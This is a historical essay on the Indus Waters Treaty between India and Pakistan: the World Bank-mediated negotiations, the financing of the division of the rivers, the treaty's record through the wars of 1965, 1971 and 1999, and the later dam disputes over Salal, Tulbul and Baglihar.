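# The Indus Waters Treaty as cooperation that survived wars without leading to peace

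## The negotiations of 1951 to 1960

The Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960, divides the six main rivers of the Indus basin between them. India has the water of the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. Pakistan has most of the water of the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, though India may make limited use of them before they reach Pakistan. The western rivers run through Kashmir, a region that both countries claim and have fought over. The treaty stayed in force through three wars but did not lead to a wider peace, and India suspended it in April 2025. In August 2026 a Court of Arbitration set up under the treaty ruled that it was still in force, and India rejected the ruling.

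In August 1951 the American magazine *Collier's* published "Another 'Korea' in the Making?" by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US government's agency for developing a whole river basin, and then the Atomic Energy Commission. He had visited India and Pakistan that February and thought they were close to war over Kashmir. He saw no way to negotiate about Kashmir itself while feelings were so strong, and thought the rivers were a better place to begin. The dispute over the rivers was also dangerous in itself. The partition of British India in 1947 had drawn a border across a connected canal network, and in April 1948 the Indian state of East Punjab had cut off the water to some of the canals on the Pakistani side. An agreement in Delhi that May restored the water, but the two countries then quarreled over what it meant. Lilienthal wrote that 20 million acres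 in Pakistan would dry up in a week if India ever shut the rivers off for good.

He proposed that the two countries plan the basin as one system, then build and run the works jointly. New dams and canals would catch water that was running to the sea, so that both could irrigate more land. The World Bank could bring the parties together and help finance the works. He noted in his journal that progress on work of this kind would give the two nations a sense of community "which might, in time, lead to a Kashmir settlement". This is a plain example of spillover, the spread of cooperation from a technical field to political questions. His argument depended on the shared works, because people who had to run the same dams would get used to one another, and politicians could then discuss Kashmir more calmly.

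Lilienthal also had Cold War motives. Mehsud (2020), in *Lilienthal's 'Another "Korea" in the making?'*, argues that his main purpose was to contain Soviet influence in South Asia. Alam (1998), in *Water rationality*, a thesis that draws on World Bank files, reports that Lilienthal travelled with the approval of the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, and believed that India could still be won over to the American side.

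American diplomats liked the proposal but doubted its last step. George McGhee, an Assistant Secretary of State, told the Bank that a joint authority could succeed only in a somewhat changed political atmosphere. Weil (1951) wrote in *Memorandum by the Deputy Director of the Office of South Asian Affairs* that the State Department had informally approved the Bank's soundings, but he saw "no evidence to support the theory" that a river authority would take the place of a political settlement.

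### The functional and the political

The World Bank had its own reasons to step in. In 1949 India had asked it to finance dams at Bhakra and Nangal on the Sutlej, and the Bank had declined to lend for works on water that Pakistan also claimed. It applied the same rule to Pakistan. The Bank was a young institution that raised its money on Wall Street, and lending to countries on the edge of war was risky.

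On 6 September 1951 Eugene Black, the Bank's president, offered both prime ministers its good offices, meaning help in reaching an agreement without any power to impose one. Both accepted on 25 September. India's acceptance surprised nearly everyone involved, since Jawaharlal Nehru had refused for years to let a third party decide the matter. Nehru added that the canal dispute had "nothing to do with the Kashmir issue". The reply from Liaquat Ali Khan of Pakistan was more striking, because he had told Lilienthal in February that it was unrealistic to try to settle the water dispute while Kashmir remained open. He now agreed that neither side should use one dispute to hold up another.

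Black made this separation a rule. His letter of 8 November 1951 named three principles, which he presented as Lilienthal's. The first was that the basin held enough water for all existing uses and for the further needs of both countries. The second was that the two countries should develop the basin cooperatively, as a unit. The third was that they should solve the problem "on a functional and not a political plane", without relation to past negotiations or claims. Functional questions were those an engineer could answer, such as how much water a river carries or which canal could feed which land. Political questions included Kashmir and the legal argument since 1948 over who was entitled to what.

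The rule let each government talk about water without seeming to concede anything on Kashmir. But at least while the talks lasted, it also kept any goodwill they created from carrying over to the Kashmir dispute, as Lilienthal had expected it would. It is not clear that anyone at the Bank saw this as a drawback. Lilienthal instead warned the Bank that a functional approach would be futile unless the two governments first reached a clear political agreement on the principles. He also noticed that Black had left out the assurance that mattered most to Pakistan, that it would keep receiving as much water as it had at partition.

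### The working party

India and Pakistan each named a senior engineer with a technical staff to a working party, and the Bank added an engineer of its own to help solve problems "without being in the position of an arbitrator". Black thought that engineers stood above politics and would work out a master plan around a table, and the Bank expected this to take only months. In 1961 he said that he had been "naive about this".

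The omission that Lilienthal had spotted held up the talks for the first half year, because Pakistan would not negotiate without some protection for its canals. Black had to travel to the region before the three parties reached an understanding. His letter of 13 March 1952 recorded that, while the work continued with the Bank's participation, neither side would reduce the supplies available to the other for existing uses. The working party first met that May. India and Pakistan then disputed nearly every part of the understanding. India and the Bank took it to preserve the position of March 1952, while Pakistan wanted the position of August 1947, before the stoppage and the Delhi agreement. India read that agreement as a right to reduce supplies step by step.

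One episode tests Black's faith in engineers. In 1953 each government appointed a commissioner to watch over the supplies. India's G. R. Garg and Pakistan's K. A. Ghafoor had worked side by side as junior engineers before partition, and Ghafoor wrote to say how glad he was to be working with his old friend again. He asked to meet and settle a simple way of exchanging figures. Garg answered that he had received no complaints and saw no need to meet. Ghafoor sent him a list of thirty-three telegrams about shortages, all of which he said had gone unacknowledged. Their friendship and common training did not lead to a meeting. Alam attributes the failure to Indian insistence on formality. That may be fair, though she wrote from the mediator's files and India had refused her access to its own.

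No measurement could settle the underlying disagreement. Pakistan claimed the water it had historically used, in the same quantity and from the same rivers. Its canals had drawn on the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej for decades, and whole districts had grown up around that water. India wanted a fresh allocation. It argued that the British had put their canals mostly in what became Pakistan, and that the drier land on the Indian side should not stay dry just because a colonial government had found it less profitable to irrigate. India did not deny that Pakistan's existing fields needed water, only that the water had to come from the eastern rivers. It also had refugees from the Pakistani side to settle on land that those rivers could irrigate.

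When no joint plan emerged, the Bank asked each delegation for its own, and both submitted them on 6 October 1953. India proposed to take all of the eastern rivers and 7 per cent of the western ones, leaving Pakistan 76 per cent of the basin's water. Pakistan proposed to keep 87 per cent and leave India only what it already used. Each country gave its own future needs priority over the other's.

Although the two plans differed, both had in effect dropped the integrated approach and divided the waters, as Alam observes. India and Pakistan had each come to division on their own four months before the Bank proposed it, so the Bank did not break up a joint scheme that they were keen to build.

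### The proposal of February 1954

By the winter of 1953 the Bank had concluded that engineers could not make the concessions a settlement required, especially in front of one another. Informal talks suggested that both sides would welcome an outside proposal, and the Bank presented one on 5 February 1954. Pakistan would have the western rivers (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab) and India the eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej). New canals would carry water from the western rivers to the Pakistani land that the eastern rivers had irrigated, and each country would pay for works in proportion to the benefit it received from them.

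The Bank openly gave three reasons: the water and possible storage could not meet the basin's needs, the basin lay under two sovereign governments, and the two sides held incompatible ideas about existing sources of supply. The first reason seems inconsistent with Black's 1951 letter, which started from the principle that there was enough water for everybody. The Bank also insisted that it had not simply split the difference. That may be true, but its plan left India 27 billion cubic metres a year, very close to the midpoint between the 36 India had asked for and the 19 Pakistan had offered.

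India accepted the principles in March. It could do so fairly easily because the Bank's line between east and west was close to the one India had drawn in October, although India had to give up the share of the Chenab it had claimed. Pakistan found the proposal unacceptable because it would have to change the source of water for its most productive farmland, relying on canals that did not exist and that it could not afford. Four years later, The Spectator (1958) called the first plan "perhaps too theoretical" about the 80 per cent of the flow that Pakistan was to receive. A share of the total flow would be of little use to farmers whose canals were far from the water. Pakistan's delegation threatened to withdraw, and the talks nearly collapsed.

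The talks resumed in December 1954, by which time the proposal was no longer a basis of settlement, only a basis for further negotiation. Neither government had a better alternative. Pakistan probably stayed mainly because the understanding of March 1952 protected its supplies only while the Bank was involved. If the talks ended, India's undertaking would end too, and Pakistan was in no condition to fight over the consequences. India was finishing canals and dams that it could not fully use while the undertaking held, and it wanted loans that the Bank would not make while the dispute stayed open. Its minister for irrigation and power told parliament in July 1957 that India "will not wait indefinitely for a settlement". The two governments could not agree on adjudication either. Pakistan wanted to go to the International Court of Justice, but India refused. India offered a tribunal with equal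 numbers from each side and no neutral member, and Pakistan replied, with reason, that it would deadlock.

The negotiations then moved slowly. Alongside the permanent plan, the Bank began to negotiate temporary agreements, each letting India draw some water from the eastern rivers for a set period. Black later counted these among the achievements of the decade because they kept a bad situation from getting worse. New proposals in 1956, 1957 and 1958 did not settle the matter. Alam observes that the terms the parties accepted in 1958, and turned into a treaty two years later, had been on offer since 1954 and 1956.

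Her explanation is Pakistani politics. Liaquat Ali Khan was assassinated in October 1951, and the governments after him were short-lived. Each saw signing away three rivers as political suicide. They also feared that if they agreed to division in principle and the talks then failed, India would divide the rivers anyway and cite their consent. Meanwhile, two of Pakistan's provinces, West Punjab and Sind, were competing for the same water. Pakistan got a government that was willing to accept division and had little to fear from voters only after the military coup of late 1958, which brought Mohammad Ayub Khan to power. The timing fits this account well but does not quite prove it, because the money for Pakistan's new canals was arranged in the same two years.

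### Paying for the division

Dividing the rivers required moving a great deal of water. India accepted early on that it should pay for canals to replace eastern-river water in Pakistan, because they would free those rivers for Indian use. It then spent several years trying to reduce the amount it would pay. In 1956 its adviser on international law, Berber, even argued that India would gain nothing from the replacement works. By the end India would not pay for the whole programme, and the Bank looked for other funding.

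The treaty required India to pay a fixed £62.06 million in ten yearly instalments, a schedule that continued through the war of 1965. The rest of the money came from the Indus Basin Development Fund, which Pakistan, the Bank and six other governments set up by a separate agreement on 19 September 1960, the day the treaty was signed. The United States promised grants of $177 million, Britain £20.86 million, West Germany 126 million marks and Canada 22.1 million Canadian dollars, with smaller sums from Australia and New Zealand. Costs rose, and in 1964 the donors added more, including another $118.6 million from the United States. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn puts the six governments' contributions at $541 million. That is well above the total of the 1960 grants, so it probably includes other kinds of aid.

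Pakistan used this money to build the Mangla Dam on the Jhelum, the Tarbela Dam on the Indus, a number of barrages, and eight link canals. The link canals carry water from the western rivers east across the plain, from one river to the next, so that old canals once fed by the Ravi or the Sutlej can irrigate the same fields with water from the Jhelum or the Chenab. The dams store water from the high season for the months when the rivers run low. Because these works took years to build, the treaty provided a ten-year transition in which India continued to supply Pakistan's canals from the eastern rivers.

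Most writers on the treaty have thought that money was the main reason India and Pakistan reached agreement, and the Bank's staff were open about its appeal. Davidson Sommers, the Bank's general counsel at the start of the talks, remarked that an offer to mediate needs an overtone of financial help, or nobody finds it attractive. Alam disagrees with this emphasis, arguing that funds to carry out a treaty are of no use until there is a treaty. She seems right that money was not enough, because the Bank had hinted at funding since 1951 and Pakistan still held out for seven years. But money does look indispensable, because Pakistan's strongest objection was to losing one source of water before it had another, and meeting that objection required paying for dams and canals.

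### Who gave up more

Each country came away believing that it had made the larger sacrifice, and each can point to something real.

In the Indian account, India was the upstream state and controlled the headworks that fed some of Pakistan's canals, yet it let most of the water crossing its territory flow on to Pakistan and agreed to pay for irrigation works in that hostile country. When India accepted the Bank's principles in March 1954, it told the Bank that it was abandoning "for all time" any hope of developing a considerable part of its arid land, which had no other source of water and would stay desert. After signing the treaty, Nehru told parliament that India had purchased a settlement.

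The Pakistani account starts from who was already using the water. On this view, Pakistan gave up three rivers its farmers had long depended on in exchange for construction projects partly financed with borrowed money. The article in Dawn says Pakistan "capitulated" and that India got all the eastern rivers without changing the position it had taken on 1 April 1948, when East Punjab cut off the canals.

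The two sides could not agree even on how much Pakistan stood to lose. India's irrigation minister told parliament in July 1957 that about 10 per cent of the irrigation in West Pakistan depended on the eastern rivers. Less than a month later the official figure was 5 per cent, on the assumption that Pakistan made full use of the link canals it had already built. Alam thinks both figures are misleading. The eastern rivers carried roughly a fifth of the basin's surface water, but they served the areas with most of Pakistan's canals and its best land.

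The two countries' plans of October 1953 allow a rough comparison of their concessions. Between its own plan and the Bank's, India gave up 9 billion cubic metres a year, a quarter of what it had asked for, while Pakistan gave up 7 billion, about a twentieth. India therefore conceded more water, and the claim in *Dawn* that it conceded nothing is hard to reconcile with the loss of its Chenab scheme or with the £62 million. Pakistan lost on the principle at stake. It had maintained for a decade that established use gave it a right to particular rivers, and the settlement replaced that right with an equivalent supply from elsewhere. Opening bids are a poor baseline because each side had reason to inflate them, but the comparison suggests why the argument has never ended. India's complaint is about volume and money and Pakistan's is about entitlement, so the two cannot be measured in the same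 terms.

### What division left out

The Bank argued that dividing the rivers would contribute to peace. It wrote in 1954 that if each country's works lay on land it controlled, and neither could interfere with the supplies on which the other relied, this "should reduce the chances of disputes and tension" and improve relations. The argument was reasonable, but it was nearly the opposite of Lilienthal's. He had wanted the two countries to depend on the same works so that they would learn to deal with each other.

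The evidence suggests that the joint version was unlikely to happen. Weil had considered a similar scheme in 1951, a corporation to develop the mines and water power of Kashmir, and asked how either government could explain to its people that it was spending public money on land that the other's troops held. The Indus works would have raised a milder form of the same question, and neither delegation offered to answer it in October 1953. Perhaps division was the only settlement available. Even so, the vocabulary of 1951 remained in use after the plan changed. Daniel Haines, in a book chapter on the Indus Basin and the Cold War, asks how a framework for accommodating two sets of competing demands came to be called "cooperation". *Blood, Water, and the Indus Waters Treaty* (Rossi, 2021) calls the arrangement one of "water-division rather than a water-sharing".

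The treaty set up a commission, with one commissioner from each country, to exchange data and inspect works, but it gave the two countries nothing to operate together. Bhakra belongs to India, while Mangla, Tarbela and the eight link canals belong to Pakistan. Lilienthal had hoped that a settlement of Kashmir might eventually grow out of Indian and Pakistani engineers running dams and canals jointly, but joint operation was no longer part of anyone's plan.

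## The treaty during the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999

The treaty was five years old when India and Pakistan went to war over Kashmir in August 1965. Writers often say that it survived this war and later ones, but they can mean that the text stayed in force, that the water kept flowing as the text required, or that the treaty's Permanent Indus Commission kept meeting. Any of these can be true without the others, since a government can withhold water while a treaty remains in force, and water can keep flowing even if the commissioners stop meeting.

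The treaty remained legally in force during the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. It runs until the two countries end it by another ratified treaty, and they have never made one. Neither government announced a suspension during the wars. Some Indians argued in 1965 that war suspended treaties automatically, but their government did not act on the argument. The evidence on the water and the commission during the wars is patchier.

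### Two, three or four wars

Writers disagree about whether the treaty has survived two, three or four wars. Those who say two count 1965 and 1971, when India and Pakistan fought along much of their border. Those who say three add the Kargil conflict of May to July 1999, when the two armies fought over mountain positions along the line dividing Kashmir. Those who say four may be counting the war of 1947–48, which ended more than a decade before the treaty was signed, or the fighting of May 2025, which took place after India had suspended the treaty.

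India and Pakistan have fought three wars under the treaty, by the most sensible count. The 1999 Kargil war was smaller than those of 1965 and 1971, but the armies fought for weeks while the treaty was in full operation. The standoff of 2001–02 is a separate case because both countries massed troops on the border for months without going to war.

### Water and money in 1965

The 1965 war was the treaty's hardest test because it came midway through the transition period, when India still had to supply Pakistan with water from the eastern rivers and had five of its ten instalments for the replacement works left to pay. India is usually said to have continued both the water deliveries and the payments throughout the war.

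The claim is right about the payments. The sixth instalment fell due on 1 November 1965, less than six weeks after the ceasefire of 23 September, and India paid it on time. The evidence comes from a debate on 10 November in the lower house of India's parliament, the Lok Sabha (1965), where the government's critics complained that it had paid so promptly. K. L. Rao, the minister of irrigation and power, told the house that Pakistan was also paying India, under protest, for the upkeep of the Indian headworks that served Pakistan's canals.

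The claim needs correcting on the water, which India delivered to Pakistan at two points. Rao said that Pakistan was getting its share at Ferozepore on the Sutlej, a percentage of whatever the river carried, which came to a quarter of the combined flow of the three eastern rivers. He also said that India had sent nothing down the Central Bari Doab Channels, which took water from the Ravi to about 600,000 acres in Pakistan.

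His explanation relied on the delivery rules, which the government set out the same day in a written answer in the upper house, printed in the Rajya Sabha's *Stoppage of Water Supply to Pakistan Under Indus Waters Treaty* (1965). India had to supply the channels only from 21 September to 10 April, and only as much as Pakistan ordered, up to a maximum. Rao said that Pakistan had "fortunately" placed no order and that the Indian districts of Amritsar and Gurdaspur had used the water instead. Beyond these rules, the written answer said only that India had been regulating the eastern rivers in accordance with the treaty since 1960, and did not mention that the channels were empty.

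Pakistan called this a breach. Indrajit Gupta, an opposition member, told the Lok Sabha about a newspaper report from Rawalpindi in which a Pakistani spokesman said that the channels had received no water since 23 September and that India was also withholding part of Pakistan's share from the Sutlej canals. Gupta asked why the government had not answered the charge earlier if Pakistan had failed to order water. Both sides therefore agreed that the channels were dry but disagreed about whose fault it was. The delivery season had opened two days before the ceasefire, so the usual ordering process may have broken down, but that is a guess.

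### The pressure to stop

Many Indians wanted their government to stop the water and the payments. On 2 October the *Economic Times* of Bombay reported that the government was thinking of suspending the instalments. It also said that Pakistan had used treaty money to build pillboxes, small concrete gun posts, along the Ichhogil Canal near Lahore. The chief minister of Indian Punjab wanted India to keep the water because the rains had been poor. The speaker of the Lok Sabha called the delivery rules "strange" because they obliged India to release water whatever its own needs.

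The government had already paid by the time of the debate, but members still put forward motions against it. Madhu Limaye moved that India suspend the water and the instalments. Another motion was for a review of the whole treaty, and a third was to withhold the money until Pakistan released Indian ships. The third was a plain case of linkage, making cooperation in one field depend on the other side's conduct in another. The treaty's drafters had guarded against one form of linkage by requiring India to pay without deducting anything Pakistan owed it on other accounts.

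Rao mostly answered in terms of India's own interest. India had paid the World Bank, not Pakistan, and the Bank passed the foreign currency straight to contractors, most of them foreign. India also borrowed from the Bank and did not want to default. India's instalment was about 80 million rupees, while the Bank was giving Pakistan 600 to 700 million a year for the works, so withholding the instalment would not have stopped construction. If India defaulted, Pakistan might take the matter to arbitration and try to reopen the division of the rivers, just as India was close to having the eastern rivers to itself. Rao also said that Pakistan had built the Ichhogil Canal with its own money before the treaty, and that all the pillboxes together had probably cost no more than a million rupees.

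Some of the government's opponents agreed with the decision. Kapur Singh, who said he took no pleasure in supporting the government, argued that a default would do Pakistan no real damage and would bring it more foreign sympathy and aid. Gupta disliked much of the treaty but opposed cutting off the water, because that would ruin Pakistani peasants, and India had said it was fighting their military rulers, not them. He also thought India was lucky that a right the treaty gave Pakistan had lapsed on 31 March 1965, a few months before the fighting. Until then, Pakistan could ask the Bank to seek changes if large-scale hostilities kept it from getting equipment for the works.

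Part of the quarrel was over who should speak for the government. Nath Pai, another opposition member, said that the payment was a political question about relations with Pakistan, and that the prime minister or the foreign minister should deal with it. When the chair called on Rao to reply, Pai and three others walked out. Eugene Black had separated the functional from the political, and members of the Indian parliament were now objecting to that separation. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, then briefly defended the payment. He said that parliament had accepted the agreement years before and that the Bank, not India, administered the fund.

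The transition ended on schedule on 31 March 1970. The evidence that India paid the last four instalments is less direct than the evidence for the sixth. The Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) puts India's contribution at $174 million, the full sum due under the treaty at the 1960 exchange rate. But it relies partly on the agreement that set up the fund, so the figure may be what India promised rather than what it paid.

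### The commission and the canals in 1965

The same award, issued by a panel that hears disputes under the treaty, contains the best dated record of the commission's work. Pakistan supplied the documents because India took no part in the case, but they include the commission's own records of its meetings.

The commission most likely stopped meeting during the 1965 war and resumed some months later. It met four times between January and early June 1965, but only twice in the nearly sixteen months between the end of its eighteenth meeting on 3 June and the start of its twenty-first on 28 September 1966. The Court of Arbitration says that the commission met two to four times a year throughout the 1960s, which would mean that it did not meet again in 1965. That range is only approximate, however, because the records the Court cites show five meetings in 1967. It is unclear whether the commissioners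 went on exchanging daily river readings while the armies fought.

When the commission resumed meeting, it took up matters left over from the war. At the meeting that began in September 1966, Pakistan raised formal questions for the first time, including one about deliveries from the eastern rivers "during the period September 1965 onwards". In January 1967 the commissioners agreed that five questions had become disputes, four about the procedure for examining questions and one about the data India had to supply. None concerned the deliveries, so Pakistan may have dropped that complaint or the commissioners may have settled it. In November 1967 and April 1968 the commissioners also agreed on amendments to the transitional arrangements.

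The 1965 war did reach the waterworks. Pakistan had begun the Ichhogil Canal in 1948 to bring in water from the Chenab in case India cut off the Sutlej, but by 1965 the canal was also a line of defence. Rao, who had visited it, described rows of pillboxes about 150 and 1,000 feet away. M. L. Dwivedi, a member who had also been there, told the Lok Sabha that the canal was 15 to 20 feet deep, when irrigation needed only five to seven. He concluded that Pakistan meant it to stop Indian troops. It probably served both purposes. The commissioners could not have reported on this, because they had the right to inspect works on the rivers but not on the canals.

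Gupta added that captured plans showed that Pakistan had meant to seize the Beas as far down as the headworks at Ferozepore, one of the two places where India delivered its water. This wartime claim by an Indian politician deserves some caution. Together, these statements make it hard to believe that both sides treated the rivers and canals as off limits, though none of them shows that either army damaged a dam or a headworks.

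### 1971

India had much less to withhold in the war of December 1971 than in 1965, when it was still sending water and money to Pakistan. Its last instalment had fallen due in November 1969, and it had owed no deliveries from the eastern rivers since March 1970. It still had to let the western rivers flow, exchange data and keep the commission going.

The commission met in May 1971, about half a year before the war. Its next meeting with a known date was in July 1974, and three others took place in between. If they were evenly spaced, the commission met once a year, as the treaty requires. Meetings had become less frequent because the transition was over and there was less to supervise. The commission survived the war, though it may not have met for some time afterwards. The two governments also kept negotiating over the five disputes of 1967, and settled them all in an agreement of January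 1976.

It is harder to judge whether the water kept flowing normally during the wars. The Court of Arbitration gives only long-term average flows, which hardly changed on two of the three western rivers. The Jhelum averaged 28.3 billion cubic metres a year before the treaty and 28.6 billion from 1962 to 1992, while the Chenab averaged 31.9 billion and then 32.0 billion. These averages rule out a large, lasting diversion, but not a brief one during a two-week war. If India had stopped the Chenab completely for a fortnight, the 31-year average would have fallen by only about 0.1 per cent.

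India probably could not have disrupted the flow of the western rivers in December 1971. The older Indian plants on those rivers that the commission considered in the 1970s were small, at 12 to 15 megawatts each. The commission's discussions of Salal, a much larger 690-megawatt plant, date from 1974. So even if the water flowed normally that month, as seems likely, that is weak evidence of Indian restraint.

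Later accounts are often more certain. Saxena maintains in *The Indus Waters Treaty* that India committed no violations in 1965, 1971 or 1999. As a former Indian commissioner he is well placed to know, but he is arguing India's case on an Indian embassy's website. His claim about 1965 must be weighed against the question Pakistan put to the commission about missing deliveries. His claim about 1971 and 1999 may well be true, but it is one side's assertion rather than a record of what happened on the rivers.

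### 1999 and the standoff of 2001–02

The commission met in 1999. By then it usually met only once a year, and its main business was organizing tours of inspection and passing on information about floods. That year the commissioners discussed Pakistan's views on India's hydropower plants and storage works, and Pakistan asked for a meeting about the Baglihar plant on the Chenab. The Court of Arbitration does not give the month of the discussion, so it may have taken place in the spring, before the fighting at Kargil began. It would show that the two commissioners were back at work soon after the fighting only if it took place in the autumn.

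There is no comparable evidence about the water in the summer of 1999. As with 1971, the long-run averages do not help. Average flows for 1993 to 2022 were lower than before, by about a tenth on the Jhelum and 8 per cent on the Chenab, but a thirty-year average cannot show whether three months of fighting contributed to the fall. Pakistan was less exposed to a short interruption than it had been in 1965, because the reservoirs at Mangla and Tarbela, if they held enough water, could make up for low flows from upstream for weeks.

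There is even less evidence for the 2001–02 standoff. According to the Court, the commission met regularly from the 1960s until recently and had held 118 meetings by May 2022, an average of nearly two a year. The standoff therefore did not end the commission's work. But it could still have gone several months without meeting, so the average does not show that the commissioners met while the two armies faced each other across the border.

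## Dam disputes settled under the treaty, 1970 to 2013

After the transition period, India and Pakistan argued under the treaty mainly about hydropower. The treaty gives Pakistan the water of the western rivers but lets India generate electricity from them upstream, provided its plants follow detailed design rules. India has notified Pakistan of at least 86 plants and other works since 1960, 53 of them small, according to the Court of Arbitration. Only two disputes had gone to an outside body by 2013.

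Most of the larger plants are run-of-river plants, which use the river's flow and store little water. The top layer of the reservoir is the pondage, a small volume that the operator may hold back and release to match demand for power over a day or a week. Everything beneath it is dead storage, which the plant does not use to generate power. The treaty allows outlets below the dead storage level only if India needs them to control silt or for another technical purpose, and it requires them to be as small and as high as sound design permits. Similar wording covers the spillway gates, which let floods past the dam, and the intakes that feed the turbines.

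The treaty's rules on dam design limit how far India can control a river's flow. With large, low openings, India could release a lot of water at once, then hold back the flow while the reservoir refilled. But Himalayan rivers carry a lot of silt, and Indian engineers wanted low openings to flush it out. The same opening could serve either purpose, so the two countries could disagree about a design without either arguing in bad faith.

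The commission takes up such disagreements first. If it cannot resolve them, an engineer serving as a neutral expert can decide certain technical differences, and a Court of Arbitration can decide other disputes.

### Salal

In 1970 India sent Pakistan the design for the Salal dam on the Chenab. Pakistan objected to the height of the spillway gates and to six under-sluices, which are outlets deep in the dam. In October 1974 Dawn reported the official position that the design broke rules meant to protect Pakistan's irrigation.

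Pakistan feared both flood and drought from the Salal dam. *Salal Power Project*, an article in the Jammu newspaper Daily Excelsior, describes a worry that India might open the under-sluices at the height of a flood and double the water coming downstream. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader for much of the dispute, also argued that India could use the dam in war to bog down Pakistani tanks. Indians replied that any such flood would do far more damage on their own side of the border. That is a fair answer about floods, but it does not address the danger of India holding water back. The dead storage came to about 284 million cubic metres, equal to roughly three days of the Chenab's average flow and considerably more days of its winter flow. If India emptied the reservoir and refilled it in the sowing season, farmers downstream would receive noticeably less water.

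The commission began discussing the Salal hydroelectric plant in 1974, and the two countries' foreign secretaries took it up in 1975. When they made no progress, they considered going to a neutral expert, but India preferred to keep talking. Its foreign minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, gave two reasons. The two countries had undertaken in the Simla Agreement of 1972 to settle their differences between themselves, and they had recently decided to restore diplomatic relations. Two rounds of talks in October 1976 produced a broad understanding, which survived a change of government in both countries the following year. Vajpayee signed the agreement in New Delhi on 14 April 1978 and presented it to the lower house the same day. The Parliament of India's *Agreement re design of Salal Hydro-electric Plant* (1978) contains his statement and the full text of the agreement.

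India accepted three large changes. It cut the spillway gates from 40 feet to 30. It gave up all pondage, so the plant could not store water for the hours of highest demand. It also promised to close the six under-sluices permanently with concrete plugs, within one year of first filling the reservoir or three years of the water first reaching the spillway crest, whichever came sooner. India could draw down the dead storage only in an unforeseen emergency that threatened the dams, and it then had to inform Pakistan immediately. If it had to remove the plugs, it would consult Pakistan and allow an inspection of the site.

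Both governments signed "without prejudice" to their rights under the treaty, so neither conceded that the treaty required these changes. This probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that the Salal agreement set no precedent for the next dam.

Karan Singh, whose constituency included the site, asked Vajpayee how much less electricity the project would generate because of the changes. Vajpayee told him to study the agreement and said that matters within India need not be raised at that point. Mohammad Shafi Qureshi, another member from Jammu and Kashmir, offered congratulations on behalf of its people.

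India plugged the sluices as it had promised, and the plant opened in 1987. Silt then filled most of the reservoir. By the usual account, its capacity fell from about 285 million cubic metres to 9 million within five years. But the usual estimate of the Chenab's silt is 32 million cubic metres a year. At that rate, filling the space would have taken nearly nine years, even if the dam had trapped all the silt. Severe floods in 1988 and 1992 may explain the difference.

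*Engineering in Handcuffs Under the Indus Waters Treaty*, from the Indian think tank NatStrat, calls the consequences "catastrophic" and argues that the treaty did not require India to plug the sluices. The second claim is plausible because the treaty allows outlets for silt. India would still have had to show, however, that its six sluices, with sills 235 feet below the full water level, were as small and as high as possible.

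A hydroelectric plant can run with its dead storage full of silt, because it never uses the water stored there. In 2014–15 Salal generated about 3,490 million kilowatt-hours, more than the 3,082 million usually given as its annual output. The silt mainly damages the machinery. It has risen as high as the turbine intakes, so sand passes through the plant and wears down the blades and the concrete. Indian engineers came to see this damage as too much to accept for the sake of good relations, and that view seems to have influenced what they asked for later.

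### Tulbul

The next serious dispute, over a project known as Tulbul in India and the Wullar Barrage in Pakistan, ended without a decision. In the 1980s India began to build a control structure where the Jhelum leaves Wullar Lake in Kashmir. It would have held water in the lake and released it in winter, when the river below is too shallow for boats. India described this as an aid to navigation, which the treaty permits. Pakistan regarded it as a storage work, which the treaty bars on the main Jhelum, and feared that India could use it to control the river's winter flow.

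The commission toured the proposed site in May 1986 and again in December 1987. Pakistan's commissioner later told the Court of Arbitration that work had been suspended since 1987. When the commission visited again in 2013, nothing had changed.

Either government could have tried to take the case to an outside body, but neither did. Pakistan had little reason to, because India had stopped building and a ruling could only have made Pakistan's position worse. India may have stopped out of caution or for the sake of relations, but whatever its motive, the halt gave Pakistan most of what it wanted without a finding that the project broke the treaty. The Baglihar dispute went differently largely because India kept building.

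### Baglihar

India notified Pakistan of the Baglihar plant, upstream of Salal on the Chenab, in May 1992. Pakistan objected that August. According to a government answer in the Parliament of India, the commission discussed the plant at eight meetings between March 2000 and May 2004, and senior officials met twice more, in June 2004 and January 2005. By then construction was well under way, and each month of talks made the design harder to change. On 15 January 2005 Pakistan asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert, the first such request in the treaty's history.

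Ramaswamy Iyer, a former secretary in the Indian government, thought Pakistan was troubled by breaches of the treaty but more concerned about security. According to SANDRP (2018), an Indian group that campaigns on dams and rivers, he believed Pakistan feared that India could use the water stored at Baglihar as a weapon. India feared having to build another Salal. Its design for Baglihar had five large gated outlets low in the dam, which it considered essential for dealing with silt.

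The Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineering professor, in May 2005. He held five meetings with the parties, visited the dam, inspected a hydraulic model of it at Roorkee in India, and gave his decision in Bern on 12 February 2007. The figures below come from his determination, as quoted by the Court of Arbitration, and from the Indian Embassy's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007), which sets out the positions of both sides. Freeboard is the height of the dam above its full water level. It is a safety margin, but Pakistan thought India could use it to store extra water.

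| Feature | India's design | Pakistan's position | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest flood the dam must pass | 16,500 cubic metres a second | 14,900 | 16,500 |
| Spillway | Gated | No gates needed | Gated |
| Sills of the five low outlets | 808 m above sea level | Too low | 808 m allowed, about 800 m preferred |
| Freeboard | 4.5 m | Too high | 3.0 m |
| Top of the dam | 844.5 m | Too high | 843.0 m |
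| Turbine intakes | 818 m | About 7 m higher | 821 m |
| Pondage | 37.5 million cubic metres | 6.22 million | 32.56 million |

To assess spillway gates, Lafitte examined data on 13,000 spillways around the world and found that 89 per cent of those built for floods of more than 14,000 cubic metres a second had gates. This shows what engineers usually build on large rivers, but not necessarily what a treaty designed to restrict one country allows. Lafitte justified relying on common practice by arguing that the treaty calls for "sound and economical design", which engineers should interpret using current knowledge rather than that of 1960.

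Lafitte found that neither side's figure for pondage complied with the treaty. Pakistan had calculated the volume a plant would need to produce constant power from a river with uneven flow. Lafitte agreed with India that pondage was mainly meant to follow changes in demand, but he assumed a slightly different daily pattern of generation. His figure was five-sixths of the way from Pakistan's to India's.

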